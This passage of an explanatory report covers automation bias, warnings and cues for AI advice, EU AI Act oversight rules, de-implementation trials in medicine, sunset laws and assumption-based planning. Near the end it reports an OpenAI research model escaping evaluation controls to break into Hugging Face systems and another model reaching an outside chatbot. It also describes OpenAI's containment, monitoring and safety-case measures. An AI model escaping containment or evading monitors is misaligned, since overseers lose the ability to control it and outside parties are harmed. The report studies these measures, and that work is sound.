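| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning roughly halved these errors in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third while the AI was on. The two experiments used almost the same task and warning, so the effect is evidently unreliable. In the third experiment, even people who had read the warning made eight times as many errors on these pictures as people working without AI.

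Vicente and Matute argue that the warning still protected people after the AI was off, because those who had read it no longer differed significantly from people who had never used the AI, while those who had used the AI without reading the warning did differ. But the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped. In the first experiment, the results favour the message "20% wrong" over "80% correct", but that difference could also be due to chance.

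The warnings did no obvious harm. On the other types of picture, where the AI was right, people made about as many errors with a warning as without one. That may be because they could do the task well without help, so they seldom made a mistake when they rejected the AI's advice. In a difficult task, a warning that made people rely on their own judgement could do more harm. The experiment took about 14 minutes, and someone who sees the same warning every day might stop reading it.

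### Showing doctors which advice to doubt

A general warning does not identify the wrong recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of a more specific measure. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. All the physicians had AI training, which had not been enough to protect doctors from flawed advice in the earlier ChatGPT trial.

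Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is one of the more promising results, because the cues could direct attention to particular cases instead of lowering trust in all of them. But the score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether physicians also rejected some good recommendations. It also does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Physicians may have treated the light as a second opinion and followed it instead of ChatGPT's, shifting their reliance from one automated source to another.

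That can still be an improvement if the models make different mistakes. But if they have all learned the same outdated treatment, the light will be green when it should be red. Testing whether doctors stop thinking about cases with a green light would require a longer trial.

### Testing the people who check

Airport security uses software known as threat image projection to keep screeners alert to threats they rarely see. The software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was not real. Managers can use the results to measure performance, and screeners get some practice at finding threats.

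There is good laboratory evidence that people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare ones afterwards.

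They also found that rarity mainly affects how readily people report a target, not how well they can tell targets from other objects. Planting threats may therefore lead screeners to stop more harmless bags as well as more dangerous ones. That is a sensible trade at an airport, where opening a bag takes a few minutes, but it would be less attractive for a doctor whose wrong rejections delay treatment. Screeners' success with planted images is also an imperfect measure of how well they would find a real bomb, which may look different from anything in the software's library.

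Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in the output of AI agents. Overseers who miss them would get a break, different work or further training. An organisation would need to plant a fair number of errors to estimate how often an overseer catches them. If someone catches 12 out of 20, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The organisation would also have to remove any missed errors before anyone acted on them.

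### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

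These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, judging by the students Bahner and colleagues warned and by Vicente and Matute's third experiment. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the law should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. They also argue that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

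In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) objects that Article 14 treats oversight as a matter between one person and a machine. She argues that professionals develop the expertise they need for oversight by working with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A doctor who gets a confident answer from an AI may stop asking a colleague for advice, and so lose a source of criticism. The concern is plausible, but Banks supports it with theory rather than a trial, and Skitka's pairs show that another person's presence is not enough.

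Article 14 contains one stronger rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate verification should work better than shared monitoring, because neither person can leave the job to the other. It will help less if both see the system's answer first.

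### Proposals for overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues propose changing the overseer's job as well as the software. They suggest reserving human approval for decisions that need judgement, and letting an agent finish a related set of actions before a person reviews them together. Claude Code's users reject a higher proportion of plans than of single actions, which gives this proposal some support.

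Other proposals concern working conditions. Employers could limit the length of oversight sessions, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding staff for how much output they approve, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures together. Rotation has some support from the flight simulation in which people detected more failures after monitoring the engines manually for 10 minutes.

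Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long people spend on each review. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex, the overseer may have stopped paying attention. But the reviewer may also have become faster with experience. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to satisfy the measure. For example, an overseer who knows that managers distrust quick approvals can leave a document open for five minutes without reading it.

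Mitchell and colleagues' most distinctive concern is that careless approval could make future agents harder to oversee. When developers train a model, they may treat people's approvals as a sign of good work. If tired overseers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce more output of that kind, which would be easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not an observed effect. To detect it, they suggest checking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire, and comparing approvals with independent measures of how well people were checking.

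## Tests of measures for retiring outdated routines

To retire an outdated routine, an organisation has to identify the routine as outdated and then get people to stop following it. Medicine has the best evidence on getting people to stop, because medical researchers have run well over a hundred randomised trials. The evidence on expiring laws is weaker, and only case reports exist for several methods that companies and planners use.

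### Getting doctors to drop a practice

De-implementation means deliberately reducing or ending a practice that is ineffective, harmful or outdated. A clinic can remove the practice, replace it with something better, use it less often, or restrict it to the patients it helps. Replacement has an advantage when a patient expects a prescription, because the doctor still has something to offer.

The simplest method is to publish a list of practices to avoid. Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States in 2012, asks medical societies to name tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. Such lists raise awareness but are not enough to reduce the use of the practices, according to Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023) in *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*

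Audit and feedback means showing doctors how their practice compares with a standard. *De-implementing low-value care in cancer care delivery* describes the usual sequence, in which a clinician-led team collects data on what colleagues did, compares them with the guidelines and presents the differences to each practice. The feedback can also cover patient outcomes. *Balanced informational feedback as part of an implementation/deimplementation bundle* describes a programme to stop doctors continuing antibiotics after fitting pacemakers and similar devices. Staff received figures on infections and kidney injuries as well as on compliance, so people who feared that stopping early was dangerous could use them to judge whether it was.

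Another method is to change the default in ordering software. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied an American health system whose software began to prescribe the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box to opt out. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. There was no control group, but a rise that large is unlikely to have had another cause. Doctors had little reason to resist, since a generic contains the same active ingredient. A new default might be less effective at replacing a treatment that doctors still believe in.

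Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, found 140 randomised trials of de-implementation programmes and could pool the results of 69. More than half of the 140 aimed to reduce antibiotic use. The table shows the main results compared with no programme.

| Method | Trials | Change in use of the unwanted practice (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of evidence |
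|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | −10% (−21% to +2%) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13% (−25% to 0%) | Low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23% (−32% to −13%) | Moderate |
| Educating patients | 4 | −16% (−51% to +21%) | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | −30% (−43% to −13%) | Low |
| Educating both, with audit and feedback | 5 | −34% (−58% to 0%) | Low |

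Even the best-supported method left about three-quarters of the unwanted use in place, and its effect varied a lot between trials. Raudasoja and colleagues estimate that a new programme of this kind could plausibly have any effect from cutting the odds that a patient receives the unwanted practice by 59% to raising them by 30%.

Raudasoja and colleagues suggest that a worthwhile reduction may require several methods at once. Heus and colleagues analysed 121 randomised trials and found no sign that using more methods worked better. The intervals in the table overlap too much to show whether combining methods helps.

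A programme can also discourage care that patients need, just as a warning about a machine can make people reject its good advice. Most of the 140 trials counted every use of a drug or test, including appropriate uses. Only 17 measured appropriate care separately, and one of those found a possible decrease in it. None of the 14 trials that measured patients' health found a decline, but half of them measured repeat visits, a method that would miss many kinds of harm.

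### Whether the practice comes back

A trial in 26 Australian and New Zealand hospitals tested a programme to stop doctors giving five ineffective tests and treatments, including antibiotics and chest X-rays, to babies with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. Hospitals in the programme appointed local leaders, trained staff and gave them feedback during the 2017 bronchiolitis season. The share of babies who received any of the five was 14.1 percentage points lower than in the other hospitals. *Sustainability of evidence-based practices in the management of infants with bronchiolitis* reports this result and sets out a plan to check the hospitals' records again two years after the outside support ended.

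Few trials have examined whether the effects of these measures last. Heus and colleagues found only 12, with mixed results. Raudasoja and colleagues found seven that measured use of the targeted practice both before and after the one-year mark. The effect was similar at both times in four trials, weaker later in two and stronger later in one.

One trial shows that some methods of changing a routine can work better than others. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested three ways to reduce unnecessary antibiotic prescribing for coughs and colds among 248 American clinicians. The first was software that suggested other treatments. The second was software that asked clinicians to type a justification for prescribing antibiotics, which would appear in the patient's record. The third was a monthly email telling clinicians whether they were among the top performers. Over 18 months, unnecessary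 prescribing fell by 7.0 percentage points more with the justifications than with none of the three methods, and by 5.2 points more with the emails. The suggestions had no clear effect.

The researchers then ended all the interventions and measured prescribing again a year later. Among clinicians who had been required to justify their prescriptions, unnecessary prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2%, close to the 11.8% in the comparison group. Among those who had received the emails, it had risen only from 4.8% to 6.3%. One possible explanation is that the request for a justification worked only while it was on the screen, whereas the emails changed what clinicians thought was normal. The relapse also fits Hodgson's view that an organisation can stop a practice but retain the routine, which the right cue can trigger again.

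All these trials began with a practice that experts had already judged of little value, so they tested ways to stop an outdated routine but not ways to identify one.

### Laws that expire

A sunset clause ends a law or public body on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force if nobody acts. Baugus and Bose (2015) report that the term in American states is typically four to twelve years, and legislative staff or state auditors usually review the law or body before the date arrives.

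Texas has one of the best-known sunset review systems. An agency describes and defends its work in writing. Staff of a legislative commission examine the agency and publish recommendations, the public comments at a hearing, and the commission votes on what to propose. The legislature then has to pass a law to keep the agency open. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) puts the total savings since 1985 at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission. But savings don't show that the activities cut were outdated, because closing a useful programme also saves money.

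The boldest claim for sunset laws comes from Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's 2025 study of American states from 1963 to 2022. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises the study as finding that states that adopted such laws had about 27% higher output per person within ten years. The Cicero Institute's *New Research* calls the study the most rigorous empirical test to date, but the institute employs Quandt.

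An effect of that size is hard to believe. If output per person would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, the law would have had to raise growth to about 4.5% a year for a decade. States chose when to adopt the laws, so other reforms or an economic boom could account for some of the difference. When Jones and Quandt excluded states that had no good match for comparison, the average effect became meaningfully smaller, and some groups of states showed small or negative effects.

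Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of all laws in the Israeli parliament's first term to 15.4% in its nineteenth. In *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) reports that most of the temporary laws studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures nearly always renew them. But the findings did not support the idea that lawmakers use temporary laws to experiment and learn. A high expiry rate does not prove careful review, because a law written for a short emergency may expire without anyone reviewing it.

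### Renewal as a routine of its own

Colorado passed one of the first broad sunset laws in 1976, and many states followed. By the 1990s, several had repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits. Florida repealed its law in 2011. The Archbridge Institute's summary suggests that the first reviews cleared a backlog of agencies of little value, and that the remaining agencies then learned how to survive reviews, which became routine. In Jones and Quandt's data, the gains tapered off about five years after adoption.

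Because a legislature has limited time, a shorter review cycle can produce weaker reviews, even though it looks stricter. Texas reviewed 13 bodies in 2024–25. At that rate, it could review 78 bodies in a twelve-year cycle but only 26 in a four-year one. To review all 78 every four years, it would need three times the staff or would have to spend a third as long on each.

Past renewals can also make legislators less careful. If the last twenty reviews all ended in renewal, a legislator has reason to skim the next report, much as a pilot has reason to stop checking a gauge that has never been wrong. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which looks at emergency laws from the COVID-19 pandemic, treats the review as central to whether a sunset clause works.

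Archbridge would make expiry a real possibility by requiring a vote for renewal and banning automatic extensions. But a useful rule could then lapse because nobody had time to renew it. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* describes an American executive order of April 2025 that told certain agencies to put expiry dates on their energy regulations. The regulations then lapse unless an agency reviews and extends them, so the agency needs enough staff to do this for every rule worth keeping.

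Scheduled review without automatic expiry avoids that danger, but it again leaves existing rules in place by default. In *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*, Manns (2025) proposes that agencies' inspectors general regularly check major regulations to test whether the original estimates of costs and benefits were too optimistic. Manns recommends a pilot study first, which is sensible because little is known about whether such reviews work.

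### Separate units and trial removals

Some of the newspapers Gilbert studied set up separate units for their websites. A separate unit lets staff build new routines without first winning an argument about the old ones, but it doesn't retire the old routines, and the parent company may keep following them until it runs out of money. Only case studies support this approach.

Vermeulen, whose theory explains how harmful practices can spread among firms, proposes that finding and ending such practices can be a source of innovation. A company with many branches could test a practice by stopping it at some branches and comparing them with the rest.

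Suppose a chain of 60 shops counts its stock every evening, which costs each shop £300 a month in wages. Managers stop the count at 30 shops chosen at random. If monthly losses from theft and error have a standard deviation of about £400 across shops, the comparison between the two groups' average losses will be accurate to within about £200. If the shops that stopped counting lose £50 a month more on average than the others, the true difference is probably no more than £250. That is less than the £300 the count costs, so the chain can drop it.

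The shops that stop the count should be chosen at random, because managers would otherwise volunteer the shops where it mattered least. The trial also has to last long enough for any harm to appear. At the British fertility clinics, for example, a short trial would have made turning away difficult patients look better than it was. No trial of a practical size or length would be enough to test a check against rare disasters.

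### Listing the assumptions under a procedure

Sunset reviews and trial removals require someone to choose what to examine. Assumption-based planning, which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army in the early 1990s, is meant to identify in advance what would make a plan outdated. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

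Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out five steps. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would require changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail. For each assumption they pick, planners choose signs that it is failing (signposts), actions that help keep it true (shaping actions), and actions that prepare for its failure (hedging actions).

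Take a clinic that uses 50 test kits a week and orders more every Monday. Its procedure is to keep 200 kits in stock or on order, enough to cover the week until the next order and the three-week delivery time.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery takes about three weeks | Five deliveries in a row arrive within a week, or one takes more than three weeks | Agree a delivery time in the supplier's contract | Open an account with a second supplier |
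| The clinic uses about 50 kits a week | Use stays below 40 or above 60 for four weeks | Ask doctors to give notice before changing whom they test | Arrange to borrow kits from a nearby clinic |
| Kits keep for at least three months | Staff throw away an expired kit | Require a minimum shelf life on arrival | Use the oldest kits first |

The clinic also assumes that Monday is a convenient day to order. That assumption isn't load-bearing, because if it were false, the clinic would order on Tuesday and change nothing else.

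Now suppose the supplier opens a local warehouse and delivery takes two days. The clinic needs only 50 × (1 + 2/7), or about 64 kits, plus a small reserve. Staff might still order up to 200 for years without the signpost, because they would never run out. The signpost prompts someone to recalculate the number after the fifth quick delivery.

A signpost is useful only if somebody watches it. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver displayed letters showing that it had lost its satellites, but nobody noticed them. The clinic should therefore name the person who records delivery dates, or have its ordering software raise an alert. The method also works poorly for the assumptions that matter most, because people find it hard to list what they have forgotten. Asking where each number in a procedure came from may help. At the clinic, staff who asked this would trace the 200 kits to the three-week delivery.

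Only case reports support assumption-based planning (ABP). Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) applied it to Force XXI, the US Army's programme for designing its future force. The plan was incomplete, so they had to add a step to try to connect its assumptions about the future with the actions it recommended. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar draws on experience with the method and describes its niche as fairly narrow, limited to testing and improving existing plans. These accounts come from people who developed or used the method, and none compares organisations that adopted it with similar ones that did not.

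### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

OpenAI used to trust that a model in an isolated environment couldn't reach the internet, but it has recently begun to test that assumption. In July 2026, a research model got past the company's controls during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI described its new precautions that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

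The company now trains its most capable models without internet access, behind three layers of barriers. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. A breakout would disprove the assumption at once. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because it shows only that those models didn't find a way out, and the next model may be more capable.

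Monitoring is meant to catch what the barriers miss. On 20 September, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the network's address system. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control system fails.

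OpenAI also wants to build up to safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through trial and error. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Under the rules OpenAI published in November, a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

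A safety case can become outdated. If it relies on evidence that today's strongest models failed to break out, that evidence lapses when the company trains a stronger one. Reviewers could also start approving safety cases routinely, as legislators can with renewals. Outside scrutiny may reduce that risk, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four groups that will independently evaluate its safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It is too early to tell whether these measures prevent incidents, since the new system has been running for only a few months and has no comparison group.

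### What reviews and removals cost

Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. In medicine, the cost of stopping a practice is mostly unknown. Falkenbach, Raudasoja and colleagues (2023) found in *Reporting of costs and economic impacts in randomized trials of de-implementation interventions* that only 18 of 227 trials reported the cost of the programme itself.

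The best time between reviews depends on how quickly conditions change. Suppose a review costs R, a rule has a small chance h of becoming outdated each year, and an outdated rule wastes C a year. With a review every T years, an outdated rule lasts T/2 years on average before a review removes it. The total cost per year is about R/T + hCT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2R/(hC)). If a review costs £2,000 and an outdated rule wastes £10,000 a year, the best interval is about 2.8 years when h is 5% and 6.3 years when h is 1%. Reviewing every rule at the same interval therefore wastes effort on stable rules and leaves outdated ones in place too long.

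That calculation assumes that reviewers recognise outdated rules and never remove useful ones. But they can easily remove a useful rule when nobody remembers what it is for. The imitators of Japanese quality management may have made this mistake when they dropped their final inspections.

A change in English dentistry shows how hard it can be to tell whether removing a routine did harm. Dentists used to give antibiotics to patients whose heart conditions put them at risk of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. In March 2008 NICE, the body that writes guidelines for the health service, advised them to stop because there was little evidence that the antibiotics helped. *Incidence of infective endocarditis in England, 2000–13* (Dayer et al., 2015) found that these prescriptions fell from about 10,900 a month to about 2,200. By March 2013, there were about 35 more cases of endocarditis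 a month than expected from the earlier trend.

Cases also rose among people at lower risk, so something other than the missing antibiotics may have contributed. The new advice applied to the whole country at once. If NICE had introduced it in a few regions first, researchers could have compared infection rates there with those elsewhere.
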